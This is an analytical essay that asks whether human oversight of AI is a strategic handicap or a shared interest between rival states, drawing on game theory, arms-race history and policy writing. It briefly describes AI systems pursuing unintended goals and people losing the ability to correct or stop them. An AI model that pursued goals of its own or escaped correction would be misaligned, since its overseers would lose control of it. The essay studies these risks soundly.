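# Is human oversight of AI a strategic handicap or a shared national interest?

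## What human oversight means between rival states

Human oversight of AI is the ability of people to understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does. It takes time and staff, so a government competing with another over AI has some reason to do without it. People who write about AI and international security disagree about how good that reason is.

Two hypothetical rival states, A and B, illustrate the disagreement. Each has a leading AI laboratory whose AI systems can do AI research by proposing experiments, writing the code, training new models and using the results to choose the next experiment. At present a human researcher must approve each experiment before it starts, and each government has to decide whether to keep that rule. Restraint here means keeping the rule even though dropping it would be faster, and acceleration means dropping it.

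On one view, oversight is a strategic handicap because a state that waits for human approval falls behind a rival that doesn't. Each state should therefore, on this view, drop oversight whatever the other does, even if both would be better off keeping it.

On the other view, the two states share an interest in oversight, because a state that loses control of its own AI is itself harmed, and a lead is worth little to a government that can't control the systems that produced it. Each state would keep the oversight rule if it trusted the other to keep it too.

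Most of the words in these claims have more than one sense in the literature, and some of the quarrel comes from that.

### Degrees of oversight

People can supervise a system more or less closely. Military writers describe the human as "in the loop" when a person approves each action before the system takes it, "on the loop" when a person watches the system act and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when no person takes part once the system is running.

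The US Department of Defense officially defines degrees of weapon autonomy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. If its operators can still stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. "In the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" the operator-supervised one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the definitions, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

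These degrees don't fall in a clear order. A fire-and-forget missile can count as semi-autonomous because an operator picked its target, even though nobody has to watch it after launch. One commentary in War on the Rocks suggests dropping the "loop" language, on the ground that it falsely implies continuous human oversight. The same gap can occur in A's laboratory when a researcher approves a training run and goes home. The system then works for weeks with a valid approval and no one in a position to stop it.

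Approval is only part of oversight. A US Senate committee finished a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would require more, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its members evidently thought supervision and rapid adoption were compatible.

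AI autonomy is the range of actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. Because autonomy depends on permission, a very capable system can have little of it. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. AI agents are systems that take actions in some environment, such as running code or browsing the web. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

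Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. By the third level, the agent already takes the initiative in planning and carrying out long tasks, so a state with systems at the fourth can truthfully say that people approve what its systems do, even though the systems do nearly everything else. The "user" can also be another AI system. If A's laboratory let one model sign off on another model's experiments, it would have an approver but no human oversight.

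### Misalignment, loss of control and superintelligence

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In a harmless example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded collecting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

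Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. If they can still stop it, the misalignment is a defect to repair. Definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the stricter condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found the existing definitions so diverse that it proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

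People who put different numbers on "the risk of losing control" may be estimating different events. An author who counts every system that won't reliably accept correction will think loss of control fairly likely and often survivable, while one who counts only irreversible cases will think it rarer and much worse.

If State A drops oversight, it has not yet lost control, because it can bring back its human approvers as long as its AI systems still obey. But A might realize too late that it needs them. People can also give up control knowingly. The *Singapore Consensus* lists deliberate decisions to release highly agentic AI systems among the ways control could be lost.

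The stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most mental work as well as people, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AGI might quickly lead to ASI, as AI systems that help with AI research produce better systems, which are then even more useful for that research. Rendall et al. think the early stages of this process are arguably visible in coding agents' current role in AI engineering.

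### Weapons, agents and AI research

A state can drop oversight for some uses of AI and keep it for others. Most of the official definitions concern weapons, where the case against oversight is concrete. A drone under human control depends on a communications link, and an enemy can bring the drone down by jamming it. CSIS makes the military case that oversight is a handicap, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from every use of autonomous systems in Ukraine. But CSIS also grants that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself. If such a weapon fails, it may kill people whom no commander meant to attack, but it will not design its own successors.

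AI agents that do cyber operations or government work differ from weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on weapons expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. How much harm an unsupervised agent could do depends largely on where a government uses it, because the same model may run an agent that drafts replies to citizens and one that administers a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three factors to consider: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do.

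The running example belongs to a third setting, in which AI systems build the next AI systems. Time saved can compound there, since faster research produces AI systems that do research faster still. Mistakes can compound too. If a system with a slightly wrong goal trains its successor and nobody checks the work, the flaw may pass into a more capable system that is harder for people to examine. Both the reward for dropping oversight and the danger are therefore largest in AI research, and A can learn rather little about either from evidence on drones.

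### Supervised use, slower development and a halt

Restraint also covers several policies. Under supervised use, a state keeps building and using AI as fast as it can while people remain in charge of what the systems do. A state might instead slow the improvement of its most capable systems, or stop building systems beyond some level of capability.

Most published models concern slower development or a halt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of slower development, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race), while a safety threshold, for instance the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.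 They wrote in the same month that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support.

Two papers consider a halt to ASI development. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose either to race to ASI or to pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state will not develop ASI if it believes its rival will not.

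These results do not carry over directly to supervised use. A state that keeps its approvers gives up much less than a state that stops, which should make restraint easier, but it also removes less of the danger because its systems keep getting stronger. In the running example, supervised use differs little from slower development, because the approvers may well set the pace of research. However, Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, whereas A's approvers are meant to make research safer at any given speed.

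*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself. A's decision about its approvers fits both descriptions, so the choice of label can determine whether oversight looks like a handicap or a shared interest.

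### Rank and survival

A state's aims matter as much as its actions, and it can aim for absolute or relative gains. An absolute gain makes a state better off than it was, while a relative gain makes it better off compared with its rival. If A and B both grow richer through AI at the same rate, both have made an absolute gain but neither has made a relative one.

Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for both motives. A firm with capability *x*, whose rival has capability *y*, earns profits of exp(α*x* − β*y*). Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so equal progress benefits both firms. If α and β were equal, profits would depend only on the lead *x* − *y*, and the firm would care only about its position relative to its rival for as long as it stayed in business.

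If A and B both lose control of their AI and suffer equally, both lose almost everything in absolute terms but remain level with each other. A state that cared only about rank would see no loss in this, so it would ignore any danger that threatened both sides equally. It would keep its human approvers only if an accident were likely to hurt it more than its rival.

Probably no government cares only about rank. But a government that cares about survival can also care about rank, if it believes that coming second means subjection. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind. That reasoning depends on the belief that coming second means subjection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes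 this, arguing that the winner of a race would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

### The facts in dispute

Even when a state's aims are settled, the two views disagree about facts, including how much oversight slows a state down. If an experiment takes weeks of computing and its review takes an afternoon, A's rule causes almost no delay. But if the systems can design and finish experiments faster than anyone can read the proposals, the rule may cause A to fall behind its rival.

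It also matters how likely A is to lose control without the rule, and how much the rule would help. The evidence here is thin. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether conflict makes loss of control more likely, and acknowledges that there is little direct historical or empirical evidence.

Who bears the harm also matters. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster strikes both sides, whichever caused it. In that case A's own approvers protect it only in part, because B's recklessness can still harm it. If the harm instead falls mainly on the state whose systems went wrong, A has a reason to keep its approvers even when B has dismissed its own.

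In its strict form, the handicap view holds that state A does better without human approvers regardless of what rival state B does, so A doesn't need to predict B's behavior. On the shared-interest view, A needs that prediction most of all, but it cannot see inside B's laboratory.

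## The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and three similar games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each view of oversight amounts to a claim about how a government ranks four possible outcomes, so game theory offers an exact way to state the disagreement.

### The payoff table

Assume for now that A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the approval rule (restraint) or drop it (acceleration). A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a state, everything considered. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

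| | B restrains itself | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | R, R | S, T |
| A accelerates | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual restraint, T the temptation to accelerate alone, P the punishment for mutual acceleration, and S the "sucker's payoff" for exercising restraint alone. Using the same letters for both states assumes that both rank the outcomes in the same order.

If B restrains itself, A gets R from restraint and T from acceleration. If B accelerates, A gets S from restraint and P from acceleration. A choice that gives A the higher payoff in both cases is a dominant strategy.

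A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for both states. To see whether an agreement could help them, one has to compare R with P. Neither state needs that comparison to make its own choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state gets 0 if both keep their approvers. If only one drops the rule, it gets ahead and gains 3, while the other falls behind and loses 5. Dropping the rule also leads to accidents that the approvers would have prevented. For simplicity, assume these harm only the state that dropped the rule and reduce its expected payoff by 1. Then T is 3 − 1 = 2, R is 0, P is 0 − 1 = −1 and S is −5.

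This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs run T, R, P, S from best to worst. Accelerating is A's dominant strategy, because it yields 2 rather than 0 if B does not accelerate, and −1 rather than −5 if B does. The same is true for B, so both states accelerate and get −1, when they could have had 0 if neither had. The strict handicap view describes this game.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police can convict only of a minor crime. In the version told in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), both get light sentences if both stay silent. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences.

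If the harm from accidents rises from 1 to 4, T falls to −1 and P to −4, while R stays at 0 and S at −5. The order is now R, T, P, S, which makes this an assurance game. A lead worth 3 no longer outweighs the harm from accidents, so A prefers to keep its approvers if B keeps its own. But if B drops the rule, A would still rather drop it too, since −4 is better than −5. Neither choice is dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria, and there is a third in which the states choose at random. People who hold the shared-interest view have this game in mind.

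The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays in place. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In Oye's version, a hunter has a better chance of catching a rabbit when nobody else is chasing one, so T is above P. Some authors allow T and P to tie, which happens if the rabbit is equally easy to catch whether or not others are chasing one. The tie changes nothing else, because A never has to choose between T and P.

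The same ranking can arise even when accidents are much worse than falling behind. If a disaster in B's laboratory would also harm A, then A's approvers protect A less once B has dismissed its own. A therefore benefits most from restraint when B is restrained too.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the contrast between these two games to relations between states. In a prisoner's dilemma, Jervis wrote, a state has both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. The offensive incentive is that T exceeds R, so A would like to exploit B's restraint. The defensive incentive is that P exceeds S, so A wants to avoid being exploited itself. An assurance game has only the defensive incentive, so if A accelerates, it does so out of fear that B will.

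States often have grounds for such fear because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis and others call this the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Faster AI research creates the same problem, because A may want it only to keep up, but B can't tell that from the pace of the work.

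Jervis also gives an example of how officials can miss an assurance game. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum ranked three outcomes. If only Britain built (T in the notation above), it would gain a considerable advantage. If only Russia built (S), Britain would be much worse off. If both built (P), the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. So the memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R), an omission that Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who argues for dropping human approval solely because the rival will otherwise get ahead also leaves out R, and without it one can't tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game.

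### Deadlock, harmony and chicken

In deadlock, both states prefer mutual acceleration to mutual restraint. Suppose A's approvers catch almost nothing that automated tests would have missed, so dropping the rule brings a net gain of 1. Then T is 4, P is 1, R is 0 and S is −5. Both states accelerate, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here an agreement to keep the approvers would leave both worse off. Oye gives the example of the Cold War, in which conflict was inevitable if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control.

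In harmony, restraint is best whatever the other state does, so the states don't need a treaty. If the accidents subtract 6 from a state's payoff, while a lead still adds 3 and falling behind still subtracts 5, T becomes −3 and P becomes −6. A keeps its approvers even while B pulls ahead, because A's own accidents would hurt it more than falling behind. Oye compares this to some economists' belief that a country does best to keep its markets open even if its trading partners close theirs.

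In Chicken, mutual acceleration is the worst outcome, so the order is T, R, S, P. The game arises when the gain from getting ahead exceeds the loss from falling behind. With a lead worth 5, a loss of 3 for the state behind, and a loss of 4 from accidents, T is 1, R is 0, S is −3 and P is −4. A wants to accelerate if B holds back and to hold back if B accelerates. The name refers to two drivers who race towards each other to see who will swerve. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), Bertrand Russell used this dare as an analogy for the arms race in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport defined the payoff table in 1965.

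Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on international politics discussed chicken alongside the prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites it among the works that showed how two countries get stuck in outcomes that neither can escape by acting alone. Chicken rewards public commitments to a dangerous course, which make no sense in the assurance game. A might publicly disband its review staff so that B, believing A can't turn back, keeps its own staff to avoid the worst outcome. Jervis lists such commitments among the tactics of chicken, along with pretending not to understand the situation.

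| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | A's best choice if B restrains itself | A's best choice if B accelerates | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | accelerate | accelerate | both accelerate |
| Assurance game | R, T, P, S | restrain | accelerate | both restrain; both accelerate |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | accelerate | accelerate | both accelerate |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | accelerate | restrain | only A accelerates; only B accelerates |
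| Harmony | for example R, T, S, P | restrain | restrain | both restrain |

The last column shows that one can't infer the game from what states do. If A and B both dismiss their approvers, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in an assurance game in which each feared the other. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts are too quick to assume the interesting games. When they see conflict, they should suspect deadlock before asking why the states missed a shared interest, and when they see cooperation, they should suspect harmony. For oversight, this means checking whether the two governments wanted human approval at all before explaining why they failed to agree on it.

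### Building nuclear weapons and firing them

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma often have the nuclear arms race in mind. But nuclear rivals faced at least two decisions, which need not have the same structure.

The first decision is whether to build the weapons. Suppose building costs 1, and a state that has them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets 2 − 1 = 1 and its rival gets −2. If both build, neither can take anything, so each gets −1. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

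Once both sides are armed, each must decide whether to fire. If neither fires, both get 0. Suppose that if only one fires, it gets −2 because of retaliation and the other gets −5, and that if both fire, each gets −4. From best to worst, the payoffs are R, T, P, S. Each side would rather not fire as long as it expects the other not to, which makes this an assurance game.

The second result assumes that each side has a second strike, meaning forces that survive an attack and can answer it. Otherwise an attacker would escape punishment, and T might rise above R again. The result also assumes that the second strike is imperfect, so firing first destroys some of the rival's missiles and reduces the damage, which is why −4 is better than −5. If firing could not reduce the rival's retaliation, it would give a state no protection, and holding fire would be at least as good whatever the rival did.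 The game would then be a form of harmony.

Dropping human oversight can win a lead over the rival, as building weapons can, but it can also bring disaster on the state that does it, as firing them can. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a rival prepares retaliation to deter an attack and its missiles can be counted, whereas nobody can count the accidents that would follow from dismissing A's approvers. Two governments may therefore disagree about T in a way that nuclear rivals with visible arsenals did not.

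Even in the nuclear case, the choice of game was contested. Amadae (2015) recounts in *Deterrence* that the strategist Thomas Schelling assumed both superpowers wanted peaceful coexistence, yet modelled their situation as a prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and each side's intentions so uncertain. Amadae objects that a state in a prisoner's dilemma wants to exploit its rival even when it is sure the rival will cooperate. On Amadae's account, weapons able to survive a first strike and SALT I, the first US–Soviet arms limitation agreement, had removed any prisoner's dilemma by the early 1970s, but American leaders kept seeking superiority. In 1980 President Carter made it official policy to be ready to fight and win a prolonged nuclear war.

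Amadae seems right about the logic. Uncertainty about B's intentions gives A a reason to doubt B's restraint, but not a reason to prefer T to R. It is less clear how much game theory shaped nuclear policy. O'Neill calls its influence on early nuclear strategy a myth, and cites a survey that found only two mathematicians among 177 strategists outside government. That evidence concerns a period before Carter's, so it doesn't bear on much of Amadae's history, but it is a reason not to attribute the policy to game theory.

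### How an assurance game ends in mutual acceleration

In the assurance game, two states can both want mutual restraint most and still fail to get it, because mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium. If A expects B to drop its rule, A does better to drop its own, and the same is true for B.

Jervis asks why a hunter would expect the others to give up their first choice. Another hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might doubt some third member of the group. Voicing such doubts makes cooperation less likely. If A's officials announce that they expect B to cheat, B has more reason to think A is about to accelerate, and so more reason to do the same. The announcement can therefore lead B to cheat even if B had not been going to.

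The size of the payoffs matters here as well as their order. Oye writes that, at least in theory, only the order matters in a game played once. That is true when a state has a dominant strategy or knows what its rival will do. When A is unsure what B will do, it has to weigh the possible outcomes by their probability. The required trust is the lowest probability of B's restraint at which A does better by showing restraint too. With the assurance-game numbers for oversight above, it is one half, and it would rise to nine tenths if the loss from falling behind were 13 instead of 5. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve without food today and so is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and strongly trusts his companions.

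States, unlike the hunters, also change leaders, and a government can't bind its successors. B's present leaders may sincerely want restraint but lose office before A has decided whether to believe them.

States also misread each other. When a Senate committee examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that a nation with no plans for aggression had no reason to fear the treaty. A state that reasons like this assumes its rival knows it is peaceful, so it treats any countermeasure as proof of hostility. If A's government speeds up research as a precaution and B then dismisses its approvers, A may conclude that B wanted superiority, when B was only afraid.

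### What an agreement has to do

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone doesn't restrain either state, because each does better to break it whether or not the other keeps it. An agreement has to change the payoffs, through penalties for acceleration or rewards for restraint. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence. Each citizen would rather let the others pay, so nobody pays voluntarily, and the government solves the problem by taxing everyone. A and B have no authority above them to do the same, so any penalty has to come from the rival or from other states.

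The size of the penalty needed depends on what the agreement is meant to achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T was 2 and P was −1. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 3 on any state that drops human approval. T falls to −1 and P to −4, which are the payoffs of the assurance game. Mutual restraint is now possible, but each state still needs to believe that the other will comply. A penalty of 5 would produce the harmony payoffs. Neither state would then have to trust the other to comply, but both would have to trust that someone would enforce the penalty.

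Jervis suggests changing the other payoffs too. A state can make mutual restraint more rewarding, or make restraint alone less harmful to its rival. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union had hardened missiles, because a less vulnerable rival would have less to fear from holding back. Making mutual acceleration worse for both states is riskier. If P falls below S while T stays above R, the prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken, and each state has a reason to frighten the other into yielding.

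If A and B are already in an assurance game, an agreement needs to give each state confidence that the other will comply. Neither state gains by cheating on a partner that complies, so in principle the agreement needs no penalties. Jervis recommends inspection, since it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. He also recommends dividing one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can see what the other does before it risks much. A and B might begin by requiring human approval for only their largest training runs, and extend the rule once each had seen the other follow it.

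Abraham and colleagues find a similar division in their model of two countries that choose between baseline and accelerated development of AGI. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of coming first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks exceed the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Although the report's title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, this second case looks more like an assurance game.

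A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma accelerates against a rival that would have held back. One that makes the opposite mistake trusts a rival that means to exploit it. Jervis thinks Britain made the second mistake in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances that a fairer settlement would satisfy. Inspection has some value in both games, because a state can't punish a violation that nobody has detected. But in a prisoner's dilemma, an inspector's report that B has kept its approvers gives A no reason to keep its own unless A would face a penalty for dropping them.

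## The argument that oversight is a handicap

Few people who call oversight a handicap write down a payoff table, but one can reconstruct their argument from four premises:

1. Human oversight slows a state down.
2. The state that comes first in AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival will not restrain itself.
4. Domination by the rival is about as bad as anything AI itself might do.

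By this argument, State A should drop its approval rule whatever State B does, and B should drop its own for the same reasons.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all four premises are true. B will accelerate, so A will probably come second and stay there if it keeps its approvers. A should therefore accelerate too, unless dropping the rule adds more to the risk of an accident than it takes from the risk of defeat. That puts P above S, which is also true in an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma also requires T above R, meaning that A would do better to accelerate even if B kept its approvers. The third premise can't establish this, because it rules out that case. Only a very large prize could justify A in running the risk when nobody else is racing for it. The argument therefore rests mainly on the second premise, and the fourth determines how much risk the prize is worth.

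### Who makes the argument

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, make the military case in *Beyond Belief*. Their subject is "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently. They think plans to keep a human in the loop are unrealistic, because the pace of future battles will overwhelm the people who have to decide. They expect those people to become bottlenecks and, in trying to cope, to take shortcuts that undermine the systems they supervise. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall did not object to people watching what the AI does, but he thought they would lose if they tried to intervene.

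Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument to AI research in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He fears that China could steal an automated AI researcher from an American laboratory, run it with less caution than the Americans would, and so reach superintelligence first. He writes that states with superintelligence will completely dominate those without it.

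Some Washington think tanks use parts of this argument to oppose pausing or banning AI development. When an open letter called for a six-month freeze, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) replied in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) that the pause most needed was one on "dystopian AI thinking". AEI's later *Our AI Race with China* includes the warning that "China, Russia, and North Korea aren't waiting for Mythos", an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. The technology think tank ITIF said in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

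These are arguments against a halt, not necessarily against supervised use. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) warns that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind, but it also recommends "strong oversight" through incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Audits are a looser control than A's rule, but someone can accept most of the handicap argument and still want people to keep checking what the systems do.

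American officials have made winning at AI an explicit aim. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". According to the policy institute NIPP, the Commerce Department withdrew the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The rule concerned exports, so its withdrawal is better evidence of a preference for speed than of any view about human approval.

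Some people who want to beat China apply the argument only to certain kinds of AI. Beall (2025), in testimony to a US House committee, promised that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Beall was open to a narrow deal with Beijing on superintelligence if the two sides could verify it.

### Speed in battle

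The first premise is easiest to accept in combat. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges policymakers to scrutinize the spread of autonomous targeting, accepts that the case for autonomy is serious because AI handles information faster than any human team can. But the length of the delay depends on the task, and a faster decision helps only if it is also a good one. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the same college as Hill and Gerras and have watched many wargames, warn in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that machines can rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

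### What a decisive advantage would take

A state has a decisive military advantage if it can overpower its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, without losses it would find unacceptable. *The Manhattan Trap* sets out two conditions that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to meet to give its first developer such an advantage.

The first condition is a sudden leap in military capability. If ASI improved a state's forces only gradually, other states could build their own ASI and keep up. They could also see the danger coming and use threats or force to stop the leading project.

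Aschenbrenner begins his case for a sudden leap with the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the 1991 gap.

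By the same arithmetic, a shorter lead is worth much less. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, said that people used to put China about seven months behind the United States in frontier AI. A seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress, well short of the coalition's lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that even months could be decisive in a fast enough "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The premise therefore depends heavily on how fast that process would run, which nobody has yet observed.

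The second condition is the defeat of nuclear deterrence. A state with overwhelming conventional forces still can't dictate to a rival that can destroy its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. Aschenbrenner suggests several ways superintelligence could remove this protection. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

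The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report his argument that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even ASI would struggle to overcome. Disarming a nuclear power is demanding, since an attacker who misses a single submarine may still lose several cities. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might in some respects make nuclear forces easier to protect.

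Fearon also asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair argument for guarding against ASI, but a weaker one for racing to build it. A small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution, but a government needs good reason to expect that a decisive advantage exists before it gives up control of its own AI research to pursue it.

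If AGI could give the winner a large strategic advantage, the race to build it would also be more dangerous. LawAI argues in a commentary on the AGI race that the danger would exist whoever won. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI undermines deterrence, every nuclear power has reason to be alarmed before the race ends, and may act before it loses its ability to retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the sudden leap in capability that would produce such an advantage is also the case in which people are, in theory, most likely to lose control of the system.

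The advantage also has to last. *Against racing to AGI*, which two of Rendall's co-authors wrote in 2025, argues that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner largely agrees about the danger, since he thinks current security makes it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. Mahmood describes a cheaper method called distillation, in which Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models. A brief lead could still be decisive if the leader used it at once to disarm its rival. But then the second premise depends on the leader being willing to attack or coerce a nuclear power within perhaps a few months.

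### First invention and wide adoption

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses in most industries and bring power mainly to the states that use them widely. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that AGI may be similar. A state might gain by spreading AGI through its economy, whether or not it built the first one, and its rivals could roughly keep pace by doing the same.

Fearon gives a practical reason to expect this. Even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before an army can use them, and the army must then fit them into existing practice. If a laboratory cut the time needed to invent a new missile from years to days, producing it could still take years.

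Rodriguez reports a similar view from Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI. Scharre calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition" and notes that AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the US Department of Defense's budget. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise finds that American models clearly lead in performance, but holds that this lead would decide the contest only if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

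If the competition is over adoption, A has less reason to dismiss the approvers in its laboratory, because inventing something a few months late matters less when putting it to use takes years. The handicap argument remains, though. Hill and Gerras quote the scholar Michael Horowitz on the importance of adoption but draw the opposite lesson, that less squeamish rivals will adopt autonomous weapons faster. Scharre also worries that competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines. That pressure would fall on the people who supervise AI in use, and it would build over years, giving a state that had fallen behind more time to notice and respond.

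Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers two kinds of advantage, which could occur together. One is a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems. The other is an artificial superintelligence that shifts the balance of power by speeding up science and industry. Only the wonder weapon clearly favors whoever invents it first.

A state can also limit the harm it would suffer from coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that the mere expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage will set off an all-out race. They recommend greater resilience, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the payoff table, resilience raises S. If A could survive B's arrival at AGI with its government and deterrent intact, it would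 have less to fear from keeping its approvers while B dismissed its own.

### Whether the rival will restrain itself

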